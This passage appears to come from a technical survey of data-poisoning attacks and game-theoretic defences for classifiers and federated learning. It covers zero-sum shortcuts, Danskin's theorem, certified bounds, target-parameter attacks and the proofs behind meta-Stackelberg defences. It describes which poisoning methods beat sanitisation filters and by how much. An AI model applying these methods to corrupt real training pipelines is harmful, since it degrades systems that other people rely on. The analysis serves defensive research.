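A second experiment in the same paper used a setting from *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024), in which the attacker may slightly alter every training image. A malicious client has far less power than this, but the setting allows a comparison with a simpler attack that does not solve the nested problem. The attacker prepared the images using a small convolutional network, and a ResNet-18 then trained on them. The ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.4 per cent to 78.2 per cent with conjugate gradient, which took 11.5 hours, and to 42.3 per cent with KFAC, which took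 3.8 hours. The simpler attack, which adds noise that makes the training images easier to fit, lowered accuracy to 32.7 per cent in less than half an hour.

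## Can the attacker's problem be replaced by a zero-sum one?

The attacker needs the inverse Hessian because the attacker and the learner optimise different functions. Suppose the attacker instead maximises the same loss that the learner minimises:

$$\max_{D_p}\min_{w}\ L(D_{\text{train}}\cup D_p,\ w).$$

The gradient then no longer contains the inverse Hessian, so the attacker doesn't have to solve a linear system, which takes a lot of compute and is unreliable for neural networks. But this objective also rewards the attacker for a high loss on the poison itself, which harms nobody.

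### Danskin's theorem

As before, $f(x,w)$ is the training loss. Let $V(x)=\min_w f(x,w)$ be the lowest training loss the learner can reach when the poison is $x$, so that the zero-sum attacker tries to make $V$ as large as possible. Replacing the attacker's loss $\ell$ with $f$ in the hypergradient gives

$$D_x f=\nabla_x f-\nabla_{xw}f\,(\nabla_{ww}f)^{-1}\,\nabla_w f.$$

Training ends where $\nabla_w f=0$, so the second term is zero. Retraining still moves the parameters, but a small movement from the minimum has no first-order effect on the loss. The attacker can therefore hold the trained model fixed and differentiate only with respect to the poison.

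This derivation assumes an invertible Hessian. Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967, gives the same result without one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets it out for a follower who maximises. For a learner who minimises, suppose that $w$ ranges over a closed and bounded set, that $f$ is continuous and differentiable in $x$, and that $\nabla_x f$ is continuous in $x$ and $w$ together. Then $V$ has a slope in every direction $h$, namely

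$$V'(x;h)=\min_{w\in W^*(x)} h^\top\nabla_x f(x,w),$$

where $W^*(x)$ is the set of the learner's best responses. If there is only one best response $w^*(x)$, then $V$ is differentiable and

$$\nabla V(x)=\nabla_x f(x,w^*(x)).$$

The theorem requires neither second derivatives nor convexity. Training does not usually confine the parameters to a bounded set, but *Shuffling Gradient Descent-Ascent with Variance Reduction for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Smooth Minimax Problems* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that does not need one. Applied to the learner, this version requires the training loss to be smooth, and strongly convex in $w$.

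If there are several best responses, the gradient at one of them can point the wrong way. In the earlier example, the learner minimises $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2-xw$, which has equally deep minima at $w=-1$ and $w=1$ when $x=0$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $-w$, so lowering $x$ raises the loss near $w=1$ but reduces it near $w=-1$. At $x=-0.1$ the learner's lowest loss is therefore about 0.10 below its starting value, not 0.10 above it as the derivative of $-1$ at $w=1$ would suggest.

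A corollary in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* does not account for this possibility. The paper studies adversarial training, in which the defender moves first by training a model and the attacker responds by altering the model's inputs. The corollary states that the gradient at any one of the attacker's best responses gives the defender a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the loss, however small the step.

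Danskin's formula also assumes that the learner has finished training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal, and notes that practitioners often stop the inner optimisation early. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, the error is modest because it is at most proportional to the model's distance from its optimum. In the one-number example, the zero-sum gradient after a single round of training is 0.190 instead of 0.182, an error of under 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the hypergradient.

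### An accurate gradient of the wrong function

The learner in that example minimises $\tfrac12w^2+0.05(w-x)^2$. With $w$ held fixed, the derivative with respect to $x$ is $0.1(x-w)$. At $x=2$ the trained parameter is 0.182, so the zero-sum gradient is

$$0.1\times(2-0.182)=+0.182.$$

The hypergradient of the target client's loss at the same point is −0.0744. An attacker that follows the zero-sum gradient would raise $x$, when it should be lowering $x$. The next table shows the result if $x$ must lie between −5 and 5.

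| Poison $x$ | Trained model $w^*$ | Training loss $V$ | Part of $V$ due to the poison | Target client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.455 | 1.136 | 1.033 | 1.058 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 1.136 | 1.033 | 0.149 |

An attacker who starts at $x=2$ and follows the zero-sum gradient ends at $x=5$. This lowers the target's loss to 0.149, from 0.5 without any influence from the poison. The best attack, $x=-5$, would have raised it to 1.058. The training loss, ten elevenths of which comes from the poison point, is the same at $x=5$ and $x=-5$, so the zero-sum objective has the same value for the worst attack as for the best.

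The zero-sum gradient has the wrong sign because the target client's data centre on 1 and the honest clients' data centre on 0. If the attacker wanted to harm the honest clients, whose loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, the true gradient at $x=2$ would be $0.182\times0.0909=+0.0165$. This is much smaller than the zero-sum gradient but has the same sign, and both would take the attacker to $x=5$. The zero-sum shortcut is therefore most dangerous to an attacker targeting particular clients in a system with non-IID data.

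It can also fall short when the attacker's target is the training data. Recall the client with one clean and one poison example, which minimises

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat xw+1)^2+\tfrac12w^2.$$

Setting $w=0$ gives a total training loss of 1 whatever the poison is, so no attack can push the minimum above 1. The zero-sum attacker reaches this ceiling at $\hat x=1$, where the trained model is $w=0$ and the loss on the clean example is 0.5, up from 0.125 without poison. The best attack, $\hat x=2.73$, raises the clean loss to 0.700, but the total training loss there is only 0.842. This is because the stronger poison is easier to fit, which lowers the loss on the poison example from 0.5 to 0.125, and the model changes more to fit it.

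### Bounds on the damage to convex models

The zero-sum problem is more useful to a defender who wants to know how bad an attack could be, because overestimating the damage is safe. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) used the zero-sum problem in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* to bound the damage from any attack of a given size. Their defender discards points outside a permitted set $F$ as outliers, then trains a classifier on the rest.

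Steinhardt and colleagues reason that if test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data, and the model does not overfit, the test loss is close to the clean training loss. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total. The zero-sum value is therefore an approximate upper bound on the test loss. With $\varepsilon$ for the ratio of poison points to clean points, and the training loss scaled to match, swapping the order of play gives a bound that is easier to compute:

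$$\max_{D_p}\min_w\big[L(D_{\text{train}},w)+\varepsilon L(D_p,w)\big]\ \le\ \min_w\Big[L(D_{\text{train}},w)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}L(\{(x,y)\},w)\Big].$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the model. The best choice is then the permitted point with the highest loss, repeated as often as the budget allows. The attacker can find this point without differentiating through training.

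Their algorithm alternates between finding this point and moving the model a step to reduce the total loss. The points it collects form a real attack, and training on them gives a lower bound on the zero-sum value. For a convex loss, they prove that the gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its models did per step than the best single model. Average regret shrinks as the number of poison points grows, so on a large dataset the attack is nearly optimal for the zero-sum problem.

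Steinhardt and colleagues tested support vector machines with an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes points too far from it. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and dogs from fish, the attacks they tried never raised the test error above 4 per cent, even with 30 per cent poison, and the certified limits were 7 and 10 per cent. On IMDB reviews, which have far more features and less separation between the classes, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent.

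The shortcut worked well on the image tasks because the model fitted the poison almost perfectly, except when there was very little of it. Nearly all the remaining training loss was then on clean data, which is the part the attacker cares about. The resulting attack did more damage than gradient ascent on the test loss itself, which seemed to get stuck in local optima.

These guarantees depend on the filter as well as on convexity. When the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, 30 per cent poison could shift the centres and raise the error on the MNIST task to 40 per cent. A federated server cannot use either filter because it has only the clients' updates.

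### Target parameters

When there is little poison, the learner may minimize its total loss by fitting the clean data and leaving a high loss on the poisoned points. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, identify this as the weakness of the basic zero-sum attack. The high loss also makes the poison easy to find, since a defender can train a model once and discard the points it fits worst.

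Their repair starts from target parameters $w_{\text{tar}}$ (they call them decoy parameters), which describe a model that does badly on test data but reasonably well on clean training data. They then solve the same zero-sum problem with one more constraint on each poison point:

$$L(\{(x,y)\},w_{\text{tar}})\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The poison has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the target, so the learner can reduce its loss by moving towards the target.

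The repair works in the case with one clean and one poison example. Setting $w_{\text{tar}}=-0.2$, slightly lower than any poison can achieve, and requiring the poison's loss at that value to be at most 0.125 restricts $\hat x$ to between 2.5 and 7.5. The zero-sum attacker picks 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.698 on the clean example, almost equal to the highest possible loss of 0.700.

Koh and colleagues find candidate targets by adding mislabelled test examples to the clean data and training on the mixture. These targets restore the attacker's real objective, which the zero-sum problem left out. They tested linear support vector machines with 3 per cent poison against five filters, each of which removed 5 per cent of the points in each class. On the Enron spam dataset, where the error on clean data was about 3 per cent, the basic zero-sum attack raised it to only 10.0 per cent against the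 filter that removes high-loss points. The table compares the repaired attack with two others, each scored against the filter that limited it most.

| Attack on Enron | Test error (%) | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with the hypergradient | 18.3 | 286 minutes |
| Zero-sum with target parameters | 23.7 | 28 minutes |
| Solving directly for poison that produces the target | 22.5 | 27 seconds |

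The last attack in the table fixes a target $w_{\text{tar}}$ instead of solving a game. The learner's optimality condition then requires the poison's gradient at $w_{\text{tar}}$ to cancel the gradient from the clean data and the penalty. The attacker can look for points that satisfy this condition without inverting a Hessian.

The attack that used the true hypergradient did less damage and took longer than both shortcuts on this convex problem. One reason is that the support vector machine's loss has a corner, which Koh and colleagues had to smooth before they could use implicit differentiation. Gradient ascent also starts from one set of poison points and can stop at a poor local optimum, whereas Koh and colleagues tried 48 candidate targets for the other two attacks.

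The repaired attack also depended less on knowing the learner's settings. When the learner filtered data by distance from the class centre and used a penalty on large parameters ten times weaker than the attacker had assumed, the error was still 22 per cent under the repaired attack, compared with less than 10 per cent under the hypergradient attack. Every attacker in these experiments knew both the test set and the clean training data.

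### Neural networks

The ranking reversed on neural networks. Lu and colleagues repeated their TGDA attack on MNIST with the zero-sum objective and also tested Koh and colleagues' repaired attack. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | TGDA, general-sum | TGDA, zero-sum | Zero-sum with target parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.79 | −0.02 | −2.79 |
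| Small network | −1.50 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| Convolutional network | −1.11 | +0.42 | −0.06 |

Zero-sum TGDA did not damage either network, and it cut the convolutional network's error rate from 0.87 to 0.45 per cent, possibly because TGDA leaves the labels correct, and correctly labelled images that are hard for a model to classify can be useful training data.

Lu and colleagues also report results for Steinhardt and colleagues' original algorithm. The figures for both networks are identical to those for zero-sum TGDA, to the hundredth of a point, so they should not count as separate evidence. On logistic regression, however, the original algorithm lowers accuracy by 2.55 points, compared with 0.02 for zero-sum TGDA. The zero-sum objective can therefore produce a strong attack on a convex model, and its failure with TGDA cannot be due to the objective alone. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm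 can choose wrong labels and jumps straight to the points with the highest loss, while TGDA gradually alters images whose labels stay correct.

Networks are harder to attack in this way partly because a network large enough to fit any labelled images will reach a training loss near zero whatever the poison is. $V$ is then almost flat, and Danskin's theorem correctly gives a gradient close to zero, even if different poison would lead to networks that perform very differently on test data. The certified bounds fail too. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that, with a nonconvex loss, an attacker might steer training into a local minimum where the loss is higher than the minimum the bound assumes.

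Target parameters are also harder to find. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the small network and 0.07 for the convolutional one, so training on mislabelled data does not produce a bad enough model to serve as a target. Suitable targets do exist, since TGDA produced networks with lower accuracy using only 3 per cent poison. But Lu and colleagues found those networks by solving the general-sum problem, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

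The zero-sum version does work on a large network when the attacker can alter every training image, because the learner then has no clean data to fit instead. With all of CIFAR-10 altered, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.95 to 16.65 per cent. The attack took 1.8 hours, compared with 162 for general-sum TGDA with 3 per cent poison. Lu and colleagues set no explicit limit on how much each image could change. Accuracy was still 85.77 per cent with 80 per cent of the images altered, and 93.22 per cent with 20 per cent altered. Keeping 20 per cent of the images clean was therefore enough to prevent most of the damage, and in a federated system the honest clients would usually hold far more than 20 per cent of the data.

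## When does a strictly competitive game make second derivatives unnecessary?

If an attacker replaces its own objective with a zero-sum one, it gets an accurate gradient, but of a function it doesn't actually want to optimize. A defender who moves first may not have this problem, because the attacker who responds may really want the opposite of what the defender wants. If so, the simpler gradient, without second derivatives, is correct and neither objective has to change. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for federated learning, and the same six researchers develop it in a later paper, *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li and colleagues).

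### The defender's game

The game lasts for $H$ rounds of federated training. In each round, the defender, who runs the server, chooses an aggregation rule and a way of cleaning the model after training. The attacker controls every malicious client and may have them send any update, so the game covers model poisoning as well as data poisoning.

Each player acts through a policy, a neural network that takes the current shared model as input and gives a probability for each possible action. The defender's policy has parameters $\theta$ and the attacker's has $\phi$. A policy that set every parameter of the shared model would be far too large to train, so Li and colleagues reduce the defender's action to three numbers: the length above which the server shrinks an update, the share of extreme values it trims, and the strength of the final clean-up, which clips or removes suspicious neurons.

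The defender's reward $r_D$ in each round is minus the average loss of the cleaned model. The attacker's reward $r_A$ depends on its type $\xi$, which specifies its objective, its method, and settings such as the trigger or the number of malicious clients. Each player wants a high expected total over all rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less:

$$J_D(\theta,\phi,\xi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t r_D^t\Big],\qquad J_A(\theta,\phi,\xi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t r_A^t\Big],\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

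The defender does not know the type, only a probability distribution $Q$ over types. It could commit to a single policy that does well on average when each type responds optimally. Pan and colleagues object that such a policy wastes information, because the attacker's behaviour during training reveals something about its type. In their version, the defender commits to a starting policy and to a rule for adapting it. The defender observes a run of training $\tau$ and takes one gradient step, from $\theta$ to

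$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),$$

where the hat marks an estimate. Choosing a starting point from which a few updates are enough is known as meta-learning, hence the name "meta-Stackelberg". The quantities that matter are the two players' rewards after adaptation:

$$\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi,\xi)=\mathbb E_\tau\,J_D(\theta',\phi,\xi),\qquad \mathcal L_A(\theta,\phi,\xi)=\mathbb E_\tau\,J_A(\theta',\phi,\xi).$$

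(Both papers leave out $\eta$ when they define $\mathcal L_A$. This must be a misprint, because their definitions of the equilibrium apply the same adapted policy to both players.) The attacker picks $\phi^*_\xi(\theta)$ to maximise $\mathcal L_A$, and the defender picks $\theta$ to maximise

$$V(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi^*_\xi(\theta),\xi).$$

A server cannot solve this problem during real training, because it doesn't see the clients' data or know which clients are malicious. It therefore trains its policy in advance on a simulated federation. The training algorithm, meta-Stackelberg learning, samples several attack types in each iteration. For each type, it adapts the current defence with one gradient step, then improves the attack against the adapted defence with $N_A$ steps of gradient ascent. It estimates the gradient of the defender's reward against the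 resulting attacks, averages this over the sampled types, and updates $\theta$. Li and colleagues sampled 10 types per iteration and set $N_A = 10$.

### The attacker's response in the defender's gradient

For a single attack type, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla V=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D,\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-(\nabla_{\phi\phi}\mathcal L_A)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L_A .$$

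This is the hypergradient from the poisoning problem with the roles reversed. The first term measures how a change in the defence would affect the defender's reward if the attacker did not react. The second, implicit term accounts for the attacker's reaction and contains the inverse of the attacker's Hessian.

That Hessian is harder to obtain here than in ordinary poisoning, where the learner's training loss is a known function of its data and software can differentiate it exactly. The attacker's expected reward, by contrast, is an average over random simulated training runs, so the defender has to estimate its second derivatives from samples and then solve a linear system for each attack type. Pan and colleagues introduce strict competitiveness to avoid this.

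### Strictly competitive games

Their assumption is that there are constants $c<0$ and $d$ such that, for every attack type, every shared model and every pair of actions,

$$r_D=c\,r_A+d.$$

A zero-sum game has $c=-1$ and $d=0$. Both papers describe strict competitiveness as a generalisation of zero-sum games, but it is a very slight one, because replacing the attacker's reward with $-c\,r_A-d$ makes the two rewards add up to zero without changing which actions the attacker prefers.

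Game theorists usually define strict competitiveness by the players' preferences instead of an equation. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), a game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their strategies, either neither expected payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. These strategies include mixed ones, in which a player chooses among actions at random. Many authors had stated that every such game is a zero-sum game in different units, but Adler and colleagues knew of no published proof, so they gave two for games with finitely many actions.

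In their combinatorial proof, they write the first player's gains and the second player's losses as two tables, and rescale each so that its entries run from 0 to 1. Because the players' preferences are opposed, the highest entries of both tables are in the same cells, and so are the lowest. If the tables still differed somewhere, the players could mix their actions to create a gamble that involves a best and a worst cell and has the same expected value in the first table as the cell where the tables differ most. Strict competitiveness would then require the gamble and that cell to have equal values in the second table too, so the average difference between the tables over the gamble would equal the largest difference. But the gamble puts some weight on a best cell, where the tables agree, so the average difference must be smaller than the largest. The rescaled tables are therefore identical.

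The mixed strategies are essential to this result. Suppose an attacker can choose a mild, a medium or a severe attack, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the defender's rewards are 0, −1 and −10. The players rank the three attacks in opposite orders. But a gamble that is mild 55 per cent of the time and severe 45 per cent has an expected reward of 0.9 for the attacker and −4.5 for the defender, so both prefer the medium attack to the gamble. No equation of the form $r_D=c\,r_A+d$ fits these rewards.

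Pan and colleagues explain their assumption in words as the property that any joint action that raises one player's payoff must lower the other's. The example has that property but still violates the equation. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) extend the theorem to infinitely many strategies in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, and likewise point out that opposed preferences over actions do not generally remain opposed once players can randomise. Because both players maximise averages, the defender's gradient requires the equation itself.

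### Why the implicit term vanishes

The equation survives averaging. Multiplying it by $\gamma^t$, adding up the rounds and taking expectations gives $J_D=cJ_A+d'$, where $d'=d(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^H)$ is a constant. Averaging again over the runs used for adaptation gives

$$\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi,\xi)=c\,\mathcal L_A(\theta,\phi,\xi)+d'.$$

Now suppose that the attacker has reached its best response and that nothing limits its choice of $\phi$. Its gradient is then zero, and

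$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D=c\,\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_A=0 .$$

The implicit term is the attacker's response multiplied by $\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D$, so it is zero however strongly the attacker reacts. What remains is

$$\nabla V=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi^*),$$

with the attack held fixed, as in Danskin's theorem. The defender still has to find the attacker's best response, but it doesn't need to know how that response would change.

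Two numbers are enough to check this. Let

$$\mathcal L_A=\theta\phi-\tfrac12\phi^2,\qquad \mathcal L_D=-\mathcal L_A .$$

The attacker's gradient is $\theta-\phi$, so its best response is $\phi^*=\theta$. Substituting this into the defender's reward gives $V=-\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose slope at $\theta=0.2$ is −0.2. Holding the attack fixed at 0.2 and differentiating $\mathcal L_D$ with respect to $\theta$ also gives −0.2, even though the attacker's best response changes one-for-one with $\theta$.

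In both papers, the formal statement of this lemma includes the smoothness and PL assumptions but omits strict competitiveness, which the proof requires. Read literally, the statement wrongly implies that the shortcut works in any sufficiently regular game.

### Estimating the gradient from simulated runs

Even a first derivative is hard to compute in this game, because aggregation rules such as the median and Krum often prevent it. Policy gradients avoid this problem because each player's actions are random, and the probability of an action changes smoothly with the policy's parameters even if the result of the action does not.

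For a run $\tau$ with total discounted reward $R_D(\tau)$, in which the defender took action $a^t$ when the shared model was $s^t$, the policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_D=\mathbb E_\tau\Big[R_D(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_D(a^t\mid s^t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the probability that the defender's policy assigns to the action. A step along this gradient makes the actions taken in high-reward runs more likely. The clients' training and the server's aggregation rule don't appear in the formula, because they do not depend on $\theta$ once the action is fixed. The defender can therefore simulate them without differentiating them.

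This estimate is noisy. Suppose a server uses a strict norm threshold with probability $p$ and a lax one otherwise, and the reward is −1 under the strict threshold and −3 under the lax one. The expected reward is $2p-3$, which has a slope of 2. At $p=0.5$, a run with the strict threshold gives an estimate of −2 and a run with the lax one gives 6. Their average is the correct slope, but half of all single runs give a negative estimate, which would make the server laxer. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes the two estimates but not their average. Pan and colleagues use this fact to remove the constant $d$ in their proof of the lemma.

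The defender reduces the noise by averaging over a batch of $N_b$ runs. Estimates of second derivatives contain products of several random terms, which is one reason to avoid them. Li and colleagues trained both policies in their experiments with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses learned predictions of future reward. Their convergence theorem assumes unbiased policy gradients for the attacker, so it doesn't directly apply to the TD3 implementation.

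### The Hessian that adaptation adds

Strict competitiveness removes the attacker's Hessian but not the defender's. The defender evaluates its reward at $\theta'$, which already contains a gradient, and differentiating a gradient produces second derivatives. With the attack held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D=\mathbb E_\tau\Big[(I+\eta\,\hat\nabla^2_\theta J_D(\tau))\,\nabla J_D(\theta')+J_D(\theta')\,\nabla_\theta\log q(\tau)\Big],$$

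where $q(\tau)$ is the probability of the run that the defender uses to adapt. The second term accounts for the effect of the starting policy on which runs occur. Nothing has to be inverted, but an unbiased estimate takes two rounds of simulation, one with the starting policy and one with the adapted policy.

Li and colleagues say that estimating this Hessian takes prohibitively many samples, so in practice they use Reptile, a first-order meta-learning method. It ignores the chain rule, computes an ordinary policy gradient at $\theta'$, and uses that to update $\theta$. If adaptation takes several steps, Reptile moves the starting policy towards the average of the policies adapted to the different attack types.

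An example with two equally likely attack types shows what this omits. Suppose the defender's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ against the first and $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$ against the second, and that $\eta=0.1$. One adaptation step removes a tenth of the distance to the best policy against the first type and nine tenths against the second. The starting policy should therefore be close to 0, the best policy against the first type, because the defender adapts to that type slowly.

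| Gradient used | Starting policy $\theta$ | Average loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient at $\theta$ | 0.9 | 0.164 |
| Ordinary gradient at $\theta'$, without the Hessian | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Full gradient | 0.1 | 0.020 |

Dropping the Hessian still achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in loss here. However, the resulting first-order gradient doesn't always point uphill. At $\theta=0.3$, it moves the policy up towards 0.5, away from the best value of 0.1. Both papers acknowledge that this gradient is biased but maintain, citing the work that introduced Reptile, that it still points uphill.

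The convergence theorem covers the version of meta-Stackelberg learning that uses the Hessian, while the experiments use Reptile, which avoids it. No single version both avoids the Hessian and achieves the proven rate, although Li and colleagues credit the algorithm with both in their conclusion.

Adaptation complicates this further because the attacker can influence the run from which the defender learns. It could behave harmlessly at first to steer the defender towards a weak policy. The attack that maximises $\mathcal L_A$ takes this influence into account, but the algorithm adapts the defence first and then improves the attack with the adapted defence held fixed. At the attack it finds, the gradient of $J_A(\theta',\phi)$ is zero, but the gradient of $\mathcal L_A$ is not, because it also includes the attacker's influence on $\theta'$. The implicit term therefore doesn't vanish completely,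 even in a zero-sum game. The remainder shrinks as the adaptation step $\eta$ gets smaller, since a defender that barely adapts is hard to mislead.

### What the PL condition contributes

The lemma assumes that the attacker has reached its best response, but gradient ascent on a nonconcave reward could stop at a poor local optimum. Pan and colleagues exclude this with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For the attacker it requires some $\mu>0$ such that, for every $\theta$ and $\phi$,

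$$\frac1{2\mu}\,\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_A(\theta,\phi)\|^2\ \ge\ \max_{\phi'}\mathcal L_A(\theta,\phi')-\mathcal L_A(\theta,\phi).$$

The right-hand side is the attacker's shortfall, the reward it gives up by not playing its best response. If the gradient is zero, the shortfall must be zero too, so every stationary point is a global optimum. The condition does not require concavity and allows many optimal attacks. For example, $-\tfrac12(\phi_1+\phi_2-\theta)^2$ satisfies it, although its Hessian is singular.

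The condition also prevents the best response from jumping. Let $\phi_2$ be a best response to $\theta_2$, and suppose the defender moves to $\theta_1$. The attacker's gradient at $\phi_2$ was zero, and it is now at most $L_{21}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$, where $L_{21}$ limits how fast that gradient changes with $\theta$. By the PL condition, the attacker's shortfall is then at most $L_{21}^2\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2/(2\mu)$. The condition also implies that the shortfall is at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance to the nearest best response $\phi_1$. Combining the two gives

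$$\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|\ \le\ \frac{L_{21}}{\mu}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| .$$

The attacker's reaction is therefore at most proportional to the change in the defence, so the gradient of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L_{11}+L_{12}L_{21}/\mu$, where $L_{11}$ and $L_{12}$ limit how fast the defender's gradient changes with $\theta$ and $\phi$ respectively. Because this rate is bounded, ordinary gradient ascent on $V$ works with a suitable step size.

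Robust aggregation makes the PL condition doubtful. When the server takes the median, small changes to an extreme value don't change the result. So if a malicious client sends an extreme value on the side that helps the model, the attacker's gradient is zero, even though an extreme value on the other side would do more damage. The PL condition rules out a zero gradient when the attacker could do better. A random policy sometimes sends moderate values, so its gradient need not be exactly zero, but it can be tiny, and then $\mu$ would have to be tiny too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition lacks theoretical justification and cite earlier meta-reinforcement learning experiments in which it held.

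### How much simulation the theorem requires

The algorithm aims for a point where neither player could raise its reward at a rate above $\varepsilon$ by slightly changing its policy. This is a weaker goal than finding the best defence, because $V$ may have many such points. By the theorem, reaching one takes $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ updates of the defence, $O(\log\varepsilon^{-1})$ attacker steps per update, and batches of $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ simulated runs.

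The number of attacker steps grows slowly because, under the PL condition, each step reduces the shortfall by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.9, for instance, 44 steps reduce it a hundredfold. The batches are large because the proof requires the error in the defender's gradient to be of order $\varepsilon^2$, and averaging divides random error only by the square root of the batch size. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires 16 times as many runs per batch, in addition to four times as many defender updates.

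Pan and colleagues note that the number of gradient evaluations matches a known lower bound for smooth nonconvex problems, up to a logarithmic factor, but this counts each gradient as one evaluation however many runs it takes to estimate. The total number of runs per attack type grows like $\varepsilon^{-6}\log\varepsilon^{-1}$. Leaving out constants, $\varepsilon=0.1$ means 100 defender updates with batches of 10,000 runs, which is a million runs multiplied by the number of attacker steps in each update. Each run is a complete simulation of federated training, which takes 200 rounds for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10 in Li and colleagues' set-up. The proof also leaves out the noise in the defender's own gradient estimates, which Pan and colleagues defer to future work.

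Some of the printed constants are wrong. The bound on the batch size has the variance of the gradient estimates in the denominator, which would mean that noisier estimates need fewer samples. Solving the underlying inequality puts the variance in the numerator and leaves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ unchanged. The assumptions about the attacker also conflict. Li and colleagues prove that an exact first-order equilibrium exists when both players' parameters lie in bounded sets, but their convergence proof assumes that the attacker's parameters are unbounded.

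### A contradiction in the assumptions, and a repair

There is a more serious problem with the PL condition as printed. Both papers impose it on the defender's reward as well as the attacker's, with a maximum over $\phi$ in each case:

$$\frac1{2\mu}\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D\|^2\ge\max_{\phi'}\mathcal L_D-\mathcal L_D,\qquad \frac1{2\mu}\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_A\|^2\ge\max_{\phi'}\mathcal L_A-\mathcal L_A .$$

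Combine this with strict competitiveness. At the attacker's best response $\phi^*$ both gradients are zero, so the first inequality becomes

$$0\ \ge\ \max_{\phi'}\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi')-\mathcal L_D(\theta,\phi^*),$$

and $\phi^*$ must maximise the defender's reward. But $\phi^*$ maximises $\mathcal L_A$, and $\mathcal L_D=c\,\mathcal L_A+d'$ with $c$ negative, so $\phi^*$ also minimises the defender's reward. The maximum and the minimum are therefore equal, and $\mathcal L_D$ is the same for every attack. So is $\mathcal L_A$. Taken literally, the theorem applies only to games in which the attacker's choice makes no difference to anyone. The two-number example fails the printed condition for a similar reason, since $\mathcal L_D=\tfrac12\phi^2-\theta\phi$ has no maximum over $\phi$.

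The natural repair is to impose the PL condition on $\mathcal L_A$ alone. Strict competitiveness then gives the defender's reward the version it should have had, with a minimum:

$$\frac1{2|c|\mu}\,\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D\|^2\ \ge\ \mathcal L_D-\min_{\phi'}\mathcal L_D .$$

The lemma on the implicit term survives unchanged, because its proof applies the PL condition only to $\mathcal L_A$. So do the bounds on how fast the best response and the gradient of $V$ can change. The proof that the attacker's steps converge needs rewriting, because it tracks the defender's reward and uses the faulty inequality both to show that the gap shrinks and to bound its initial size. Tracking the attacker's shortfall $\Delta_n$ after $n$ steps avoids the problem. If $M$ limits how fast the attacker's gradient changes with $\phi$, and $\sigma^2/N_b$ is the variance of an estimate from $N_b$ runs, the standard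 argument for steps of size $1/M$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\Delta_{n+1}]\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{M}\Big)\mathbb E[\Delta_n]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2MN_b}.$$

The first term shrinks geometrically, so the attacker again needs $O(\log\varepsilon^{-1})$ steps. The noise adds at most $\sigma^2/(2\mu N_b)$. The distance to the nearest best response is at most $\sqrt{2\Delta_n/\mu}$, and the error in the defender's gradient is at most $L_{12}$ times that distance, so batches of $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ are still enough. The rest of the proof uses only this error and the smoothness of $V$. The repair therefore changes some constants and step sizes but not the stated rates.

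### When the game is only nearly strictly competitive

Pan and colleagues warn that relaxing strict competitiveness could break the shortcut, but they do not estimate by how much. The size of the error follows from the same derivation. Suppose that

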